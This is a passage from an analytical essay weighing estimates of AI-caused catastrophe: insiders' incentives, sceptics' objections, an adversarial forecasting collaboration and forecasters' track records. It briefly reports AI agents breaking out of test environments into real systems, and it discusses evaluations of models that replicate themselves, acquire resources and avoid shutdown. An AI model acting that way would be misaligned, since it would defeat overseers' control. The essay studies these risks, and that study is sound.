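The warnings also created a political risk for investors. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers" for the following week. A ban would destroy much of the future business that Anthropic's new shareholders were paying for. The shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, so the warnings didn't ruin the sale. Nobody knows what investors would have paid without the warnings, so the rise doesn't show whether they helped.

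A better comparison is with statements from companies that weren't preparing to go public. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, has been publicly traded for more than 20 years, yet Nanda's estimate of at least 10% was similar to Hubinger's. This suggests that Anthropic's share sale isn't needed to explain estimates this high. Other motives common to both companies could still explain them, as could hiring similar people.

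### Who joins, who leaves and who stays

Fear of AI catastrophe led some people to found or join AI companies. Chivers notes that Christiano and Amodei co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, five years before Amodei co-founded Anthropic, so their concern can't have come originally from the systems they have seen since. Hubinger and Marks both lead safety teams, and a company that recruits people to prevent a catastrophe will employ many who think one is likely. Its staff could have high estimates even if nothing they saw at work had raised them.

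Coxon's case is less vulnerable to this objection because he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, rather than on a safety team. Selection can also lower insiders' estimates. People who think building frontier AI is indefensible are unlikely to apply for these jobs, and some employees who come to think so resign. It's hard to say whether selection makes a company's staff more or less worried overall unless we know how many people the company loses or never attracts for this reason.

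People who leave a company can speak more freely about it, but their information soon goes out of date. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher who appears in the Palisade videos, left OpenAI in 2024, before the company built any of its current models. She could describe how teams had become more isolated from one another and how staff found it harder to influence the company's direction, but she can't know from direct experience how well the safeguards work now. Palisade also collected testimony from people who wanted to share their concerns, so its videos can't show how common those concerns are.

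Employees who stay have more recent information than those who have left, but also a stronger reason to defend the company. Someone who puts the chance of extinction above 10% and still works on frontier AI needs a justification, and the usual one is that less careful rivals would build it anyway. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem. He argued that they should "just slow down" if the work is that dangerous.

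These interests probably affected how Coxon and Hubinger judged Anthropic. Coxon, who was leaving the company, thought it was behaving irresponsibly, while Hubinger, who was staying, thought it was "trying its best". Each judgement supports the speaker's own decision, which is a reason for caution about both. Their agreement that AI could kill everyone is more credible because their interests differed by then, but it isn't independent confirmation, since they had worked at the same company.

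Christiano is in an unusual position because he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in the same week that he issued his warning. As a board member he has a duty to the organisation, so he might be expected to reassure people. But as a new member of the safety committee, he also has a reason to stress how much it is needed.

Christiano's statement is still useful because it describes a change in his view. He had worried about AI for at least a decade, so another general warning would have added little, but in September he said he *now* saw a meaningful risk in the very near term. A person's temperament and the reasons a company hired them affect their old estimate as well as their new one, so a change is more likely to reflect something they have learned. By the same test, Amodei's 25% adds little to the range he had already given.

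Public evidence can also change an insider's mind. In September, Christiano could have been reacting to the same hacking incidents as everyone else. Insiders make the best use of their advantage when they explain what changed their estimate, such as a safeguard that failed or a model that improved faster than expected, and let an outside reviewer examine the evidence.

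## The case against relying on any of these numbers

Some critics reject the choice between forecasters, researchers and insiders because they think nobody has a sound way to put a probability on AI catastrophe. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in July 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept such forecasts as academic research and think companies may find them helpful, but they object to governments using them to justify laws.

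Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is political. A ban on openly releasing powerful AI models, for example, would hurt people and companies who benefit from those models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic government has to give those people reasons they could accept, and that an unexplained figure of 10% isn't a reason. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence.

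### Three ways to support a forecast

A forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past frequencies, a reliable model of how the event would come about, or a good record on similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can justify an estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe.

Car insurers estimate risk from past frequencies. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar, a variation they can tolerate. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

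A good model can make up for a lack of historical data. No one has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to larger ones. They can also estimate from nuclear test data how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers extrapolating from deaths caused by AI. There have been too few deaths to establish a trend, and any result would describe current systems, not the future ones people fear.

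A forecaster's good record may not justify trusting their estimate of AI catastrophe either. Narayanan and Kapoor say that we wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who predicted an alien landing without evidence, because the skill might not carry over. They also calculate that it could take a hundred million forecasts to expose someone who never gives a probability below 1%, because overestimating very unlikely events barely affects the score.

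Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published figures are guesses, and cite as evidence the 2022 tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Participants' written reasons included a scenario in which an AI cools the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

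The argument is convincing when applied to the overall probability of catastrophe, but weaker when applied to the steps that lead to one. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that little evidence could change anyone's mind about the risk. Since then, AI agents have broken out of test environments and into real organisations' systems. Those incidents are evidence about how well developers control their AI systems, though we can't use them to work out the chance that a tenth of humanity dies.

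Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, mainly because people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it. They set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low because, they argue, anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for lawmaking, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows that unreliable reasoning can also make an estimate too low. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation is flawed and the risk is really 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure. The superforecasters' estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2030 was one in a million, low enough that even a small chance of faulty reasoning matters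 a great deal.

### From bad numbers to the burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor still list the 2024 essay among the foundational ones in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, but they have since written more about what governments should do without such numbers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predicted that AI would change society over decades and chose not to give probabilities for their predictions. They wanted governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

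That September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warned policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction". Their example was Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote an essay in 2021 about what 2026 would look like. They found his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but those about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he later conceded. This is a single case, but it fits the worry that people who understand AI may still misjudge how society will respond to it.

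The latest version of this argument, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), hardly mentions probabilities. It argues that restrictions need a stronger justification if they target harm that hasn't happened yet, burden people who wouldn't cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. Limits on which models a company may release usually meet at least the first two conditions.

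### "A hunch with a percent sign"

The warnings from Anthropic's staff in September 2026 gave these arguments a much larger audience. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and said that averaging many experts' hunches only turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". She also claimed that studies show experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's, and quoted the 2023 survey of AI researchers. But the passage she quotes says only that such experts often forecast poorly, and they could do so and still forecast better than the public.

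The economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what the numbers are for. He retells a story about a large mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their figures might have been accurate, but they hadn't considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. A correct p(doom) could be just as unhelpful, because a 5% risk mostly from engineered viruses calls for different laws from a 5% risk mostly from losing control of AI.

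Harford thinks better of a project in which AI systems forecast losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses, and the results may reveal something about the forecasts of larger ones. Both writers also complain that talk of extinction distracts people from other dangers. This complaint is about how people use the figures, and it would apply even if the figures were right.

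Geoffrey Hinton agrees with the sceptics that these numbers are guesses, but he gives one himself. In August 2026 he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports, yet his own figure is 10–20%. In September he told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody knew how to give a sensible estimate. According to ifeng's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, he also thought it would be silly to say only 1%.

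Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that month that Hinton's number had no basis in science or research. According to ifeng's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything, only trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He added that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over.

Hinton's position is more consistent than it sounds, because someone can be unable to choose between 5% and 20% and still be sure that 0.01% is wrong. But the car comparison works only if the figure is roughly right, since most people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of rolling over. If 1% is silly, the median superforecaster's 0.38% is too, and Hinton can't show that by calling every estimate a guess.

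A number offered as a warning can also change meaning when others repeat it. Axios notes that people inside an AI company may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear a safety alarm. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her own 15% estimate as techno-optimistic, a label Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve for a figure about a thousand times lower.

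### Why small probabilities are hard to state

Most people have little practice with probabilities below 1%. An event with a 1% chance each year has a 45% chance of happening at least once in 60 years. If the annual chance is 0.1%, this falls to 6%. Most people would therefore see either event once or twice at most, so experience would hardly teach them to tell the two probabilities apart. The dispute over whether AI-caused extinction has a 0.38% or a 3% chance is largely about probabilities that people have rarely had to distinguish.

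To test response formats, the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 30 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of rare events. With 8 billion people alive, the first answer implies 400 million expected deaths and the second about 270.

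The test changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show which answer was better. A percentage box may encourage people to enter a small whole number, while examples such as deaths from lightning may suggest that a tiny answer is expected. Forecasters who work with odds every day would probably give steadier answers, but that is a guess, because the organisers ran this test only on the public.

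Experts' answers also depend on the format of the question, as the 2023 survey's conflicting dates for human-level AI showed. The 2016 survey found the same effect, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) says that earlier research gave no clear guidance on which format produced more accurate answers. Format may also help explain the Harvard audience's high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that the audience chose from ranges such as 40–60%, whereas the AI researchers typed a number.

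In a 2013 passage quoted in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), Tetlock and the risk writer Nassim Taleb also acknowledged that nobody had worked out how to run a tournament for probabilities below 1%.

### Deciding without a number

Whether or not a government trusts the forecasts, its decision to act or not implies something about the risk. The $10 trillion measure discussed earlier would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction this century. If each life is valued at $1 million, the measure's benefit equals its cost when that risk is 1.25%. A government that rejects the measure is behaving as if the risk were lower than that, even if no official has named a figure.

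This reply refutes the idea that ignoring probabilities is neutral. It doesn't show whether the risk is above or below the 1.25% threshold, which itself depends on the value placed on a life and the measure's effectiveness. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that effectiveness is especially hard to estimate for AI. Companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so it is unclear what would happen without safety work. Climate scientists can at least compare a policy with a scenario in which nobody tries to cut emissions.

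Narayanan and Kapoor could also answer that a government may reject a measure because its supporters haven't met the burden of proof. A jury that thinks a defendant is probably guilty should still acquit if there is reasonable doubt. But the jury's rule assumes that convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Wrongly rejecting a measure on AI could kill billions of people, so putting the burden of proof on its supporters needs a separate defence.

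Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities can be useful for policy even when the event is unique. One advantage, according to Hickman, is accountability, because people can track who makes accurate predictions about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, and they accept that a unique event can in principle be given a probability. But this kind of accountability doesn't apply to extinction itself, because nobody would be left to check the forecast.

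### Using a range

A range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure, and sometimes it is enough to make a decision. The middle half of the tournament's AI experts put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. On the assumptions above, removing a tenth of that risk is worth between $2 trillion and $96 trillion. A measure that did so would therefore be worth its cost anywhere in the range if it cost $1 trillion, but not if it cost $100 trillion.

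The $10 trillion measure passes in only part of the range, so the range doesn't help us decide whether to adopt it. The $1 trillion measure is no longer certain to pass either if we use the superforecasters' range, which starts close to zero, so someone still has to decide whose range to use.

When a range doesn't settle the matter, the usual method is to average the possibilities. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 5%, the median is 0.1% but the mean is 1.7%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules inflate estimates by rewarding forecasters who report the mean, when the median may be closer to what they believe. For a cost-benefit analysis, though, the mean is the right figure, because it counts the one-in-three chance that the risk is 5%. But nearly all of the 1.7% comes from the highest guess. If the forecaster gave that guess a weight of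 a tenth and split the rest equally, the mean would fall to about 0.55%, and the $10 trillion measure would fail the cost-benefit test.

### Policies that are sound across the range

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across many estimates of the risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. In 2026 they suggested paying people to find security flaws, helping hospitals and power grids test their defences, and screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. These measures would also help against hackers and terrorists who don't use AI. Jackson (2026) makes an economic case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, arguing that countries which handle accidents and misuse well will gain more from AI over time.

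Judging measures by their ordinary benefits answers the objection that rejecting all the numbers leaves no way to choose. A measure whose ordinary benefits exceed its cost is worth adopting at any probability of catastrophe, so nobody has to settle first whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%. This approach also fits Tetlock's view that better short-term forecasts and planning for extreme risks complement each other.

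Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. Englander added that policies should also do well if the risk turns out to be high.

Their preference for resilience also depends on predictions, although they don't attach percentages to them. They expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and they expect people to stay in control of it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the slow spread and argues that control is not enough if AI systems don't share human goals. If those critics are right, better DNA screening would still make engineered pandemics less likely but would do little about an AI system that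 its developers could no longer stop.

A government can also prepare for restrictions without imposing them yet. *Radical Optionality* argues for building the expertise and institutions to govern advanced AI while its effects remain deeply uncertain. The argument doesn't need a precise probability, but it does assume a "real possibility" of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years. Judging whether that possibility is real is much easier than choosing between 0.38% and 3%. But preparing only postpones the harder judgement, because a long halt to frontier development would be a very damaging mistake if the risk is tiny and could be worth almost any sacrifice if the risk is 10%.

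## What concerned experts and sceptical forecasters disagree about

The dispute over the size of the risk would be easier to settle if each side could name evidence that would change its mind. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to look for such evidence. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the report in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

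The organisers chose the participants for their views. The 11 "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well, and the organisers expected them to give estimates above 10%. The two groups' medians therefore don't show what superforecasters or AI experts in general believe.

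The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which fewer than a million people were alive, or world output was below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to governments and the public starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the debate itself changed estimates even less than the medians suggest.

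### Understanding the other side was not enough

After the 2022 tournament, critics suspected that the participants had barely engaged with one another. In this project, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's views. The sceptics also read a set of essays on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

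In a survey at the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group's list of arguments for concern included the argument that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, while the sceptics' list of arguments for concern left it out. The sceptics may have missed the argument that shaped how the concerned group approached the question.

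Adversarial collaborations often leave participants' beliefs much as they were. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one described a change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### How to score a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which in this study are questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers would change someone's estimate for 2100. A good crux has a real chance of going either way, and its answer would change the estimate a lot. The researchers scored each question by the expected change in one person's estimate and by the expected reduction in the gap between two people's estimates.

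The best crux for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in real-world conditions. The table shows the answers of a pair of participants whose score on this question was the median for all 121 possible pairs. The report calls them Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned.

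| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of existential catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Estimate if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To find the expected gap, we need a single probability of a yes. The researchers take the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which gives about 22.2%:

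0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The answer should therefore bring Blake and Yael about one point closer, out of nearly 23. The official score uses a logarithmic measure of disagreement, on which the expected reduction is 5.35%. (Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the original gap and report a fall of 1.2 points.)

If the answer is yes, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake's view would hardly change. Their disagreement is expected to shrink only because the answer is more likely to be no, which would reassure Yael and bring their views closer.

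The score is low partly because a person's current estimate has to equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it above 1%, so the sceptics couldn't have expected any question to move them far. The researchers also didn't ask what participants would think if several cruxes came true together, which might move them more than any single one.

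### The leading cruxes in late 2026

The table gives each group's median answers for six of the questions. The risk columns show the estimated risk of existential catastrophe if the answer is yes, then if it is no. Because each figure is a separate median, the figures in a row may come from different people.

| By 2030, will… | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / no | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / no |
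|---|---|---|---|---|
| an evaluator find the three abilities above? | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
| developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power? | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 30% | 30% / 18% |
| AI solve one of several famous mathematics problems? | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% | 10% | 20% / 24% |
| three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32% |
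| experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment? | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 5% | 2% / 24% |
| the median superforecaster from 2022 put AI-caused extinction at 5% or more? | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |

The mathematics question was whether AI would supply the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. It now looks settled. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude, guided by a mathematician, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. Both groups had thought this unlikely, though the sceptics thought it twice as likely as the concerned group did. Yet the median sceptic's risk estimate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's would be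 slightly lower than if it hadn't happened. A sceptic who still thinks the risk is tiny after the proof is therefore reacting as the sceptics said they would. But participants spent only about ten minutes on this question, and nobody asked how they would react if the answer came in 2026 rather than 2029.

The questions about autonomy are less clear. AI agents have broken into real organisations' systems during tests, and hacking counts as power-seeking in the question about disabling a system, but that question also requires developers to try to disable or destroy the system afterwards. The evaluators' question is harder to satisfy because models must show all three abilities. In October, METR considered Anthropic's July models still limited, which suggests the answer is not yes so far, but the question stays open until the end of 2030.

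Two of the five alignment researchers have spoken publicly. Paul Christiano is unlikely to have halved his estimate, given his warning in September 2026. We would need to know what Neel Nanda thought in 2023 to tell whether his figure of at least 10% for extinction is a change. A theoretical solution to alignment seems some way off, judging by Evan Hubinger's September 2026 post.

Another question was whether an AI system would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting for public* describes cheap AI forecasting at that level as close. If such a system arrives by 2030, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

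### Whether people update as they said they would

The project's own evidence is discouraging. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some revised them sharply within weeks because policymakers were paying more attention. One participant lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason.

Participants' answers also changed with the time they spent. One question asked about two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. Concerned participants' median risk estimate if the disasters happened was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour, which was lower than the estimate they had started with.

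Most of the questions resolve in 2030, so for now the best evidence comes from similar groups. Superforecasters in 2026 expected faster progress on software tasks than experts did, but we can't tell from this whether they have become more worried. In the 2023 project, questions about what AI could do were mostly poor cruxes. For example, both groups thought AI would probably write long, bug-free programs by 2030, and the median sceptic's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe was 0.12% whether it did or not.

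The experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% in 2022 and 5% in 2026, but the institute recruited the 2022 and 2026 groups separately, so the drop doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

### Similar dangers, different centuries

The groups agreed much more closely about the long run. The sceptics saw a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. They differed over what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

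One survey question covered a wider set of harms caused by AI or its misuse: extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and a fall in the typical person's life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes at least one of these harms | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

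The last row implies a 30% chance of serious harm for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The medians in a column don't have to add up to 100%. Even for the period before 2100, the concerned group's estimate for these wider harms was less than five times the sceptics', while its estimate for existential catastrophe was more than 160 times theirs.

The totals are better evidence of what the sceptics believe than of what will happen, because nobody has shown that they can forecast a thousand years ahead. The sceptics think AI could eventually do great harm but will take much longer to gain that much power than the concerned experts expect. In their view, some important tasks will need humans for a long time, robots will improve more slowly than software, and society may choose not to use the most powerful systems widely. Several considered their own low estimates alarming. One thought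 that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

The two groups disagree about more than timing. The concerned group put the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 at 12%, and the sceptics at about 0.02%. Concerned participants argued that an AI system with almost any ambitious goal would want resources that humans use. Sceptics replied that an AI could have countless goals and that few would give it a reason to kill everyone. The groups were also far apart on the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the gap isn't mainly about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

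### Which claim is extraordinary?

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within decades. The concerned participants found it more extraordinary that humans could live safely alongside something much more intelligent, since the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents.

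A participant known as Teshi described how sceptics list the things that must go wrong before everyone dies, while concerned participants list the things that must go right for people to survive, and how this affects the arithmetic. Suppose each list has five steps. If each step towards disaster has a 30% chance, the risk is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If each step towards safety has a 95% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The chances for each step are invented and none is extreme, but the resulting risks are close to the two groups' medians. Both calculations assume that the steps are independent. If one failure makes the next more likely, the first calculation understates the risk and the second overstates it.

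Participants sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same hypothetical event. Ten said that if world output grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070, they would raise their estimate of the risk, and eight said they would lower it. Some thought such growth would mean that AI had become dangerously powerful, while others thought it would mean that humans had learned to control it.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned participants trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about why. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, whatever kind of argument they usually prefer. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it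 is wrong too. The second reader has a point, but the organisers had picked sceptics who had already spent months on the subject in 2022 and whose estimates had stayed below 1%, so their resistance in 2023 is weaker evidence against the argument than resistance from newcomers would be.

### Why credentials can't settle it

Each group gave most weight to people like its own members. Of the questions that resolve by 2030, the sceptics found the one about whether superforecasters would become more worried most informative, while the concerned group chose the one about whether alignment researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic would ignore the alignment researchers' change of mind. A policymaker who cites one group's qualifications to settle the dispute will probably persuade only those who already trusted that group.

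Ordinary evidence won't close the gap quickly. To move from the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%, someone would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, and a single alarming test result is rarely that strong.

Credentials can be a reason to trust someone's answer to particular questions, such as whether a safeguard works or how quickly governments will respond, but they don't show whether AI should be compared with earlier technologies or with the arrival of a more intelligent species. Anyone who uses one group's estimate should say which comparison they accept and why it suits AI. Karger, who helped run the project, presents both groups' estimates as starting points for debate and told Rodriguez and Harris that "they might both be wrong".

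## Whether accuracy on short-range questions carries over to long-range risk

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within a year. Using their estimates of AI catastrophe makes sense if the same skill extends to questions about 2100, which nobody can check yet. But some of the 2022 tournament's shorter-range questions have resolved, so researchers can see whether the participants who answered them most accurately were more or less worried about AI catastrophe than the others. A few much older forecasts can also be checked because their dates have passed.

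### The tournament's first 38 answers

The 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, who scored about as well as the bottom 3% of participants.

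The totals are similar, but the experts did better on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
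| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' probabilities as on the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. But all four resulted from the same rapid improvement in language models, so anyone who failed to expect it was likely to miss several of them. Each result on its own favours the experts by a factor of only two to four. Together, the four favour them by more than that, but by much less than 65.

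Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000.

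In these examples, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI, where change was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. The tie between the groups may therefore depend partly on the mix of questions. With more questions about AI benchmarks and fewer about hydrogen, the experts might have been more accurate overall.

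Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts did better than individuals by about one standard deviation, which would put it ahead of roughly 84% of them. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

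The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rule gives AI catastrophe a probability of zero, which will score perfectly as long as no catastrophe occurs. So a method can do well on such questions and still be useless for estimating catastrophic risk.

To test whether accuracy was linked to worry, the institute also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. One of Clancy's arguments for the superforecasters was that participants who predicted other people's answers well gave lower risk estimates. The institute's result weakens that argument, because participants who predicted events well did not give lower estimates.

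The study could have missed a moderate correlation, in either direction, between forecasting skill and estimated risk. With 169 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and scores on a few dozen questions depend a lot on luck. Suppose the true correlation between skill and estimated risk is −0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflects skill. The observed correlation would then be about −0.3 × √0.25 = −0.15, right at the limit of what the study could detect. But so far, the tournament doesn't support using the superforecasters' low estimates on the grounds that accurate people give low estimates.

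### Faster AI and more dangerous AI

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but their own answers suggest that correcting for this would raise their estimate of extinction risk only modestly. In the survey after the tournament, they raised that estimate from 0.225% to 1% when asked to assume that cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. That is half the 2% that AI experts gave without any such assumption. The remaining gap is about what very capable AI would do and how people would respond, and an AI's gold medal in mathematics is not much evidence about either.

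Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Forecasts by superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind were too low by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

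The experts' and superforecasters' expectations have since moved much closer together. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked its expert panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale from 1 to 10 where credit cards are an example of level 7, electricity of level 8 and agriculture of level 9. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap.

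In the same survey, both groups estimated when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The definition required a commercial system that could outperform the top tenth of professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median estimate in both groups was an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it did happen, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

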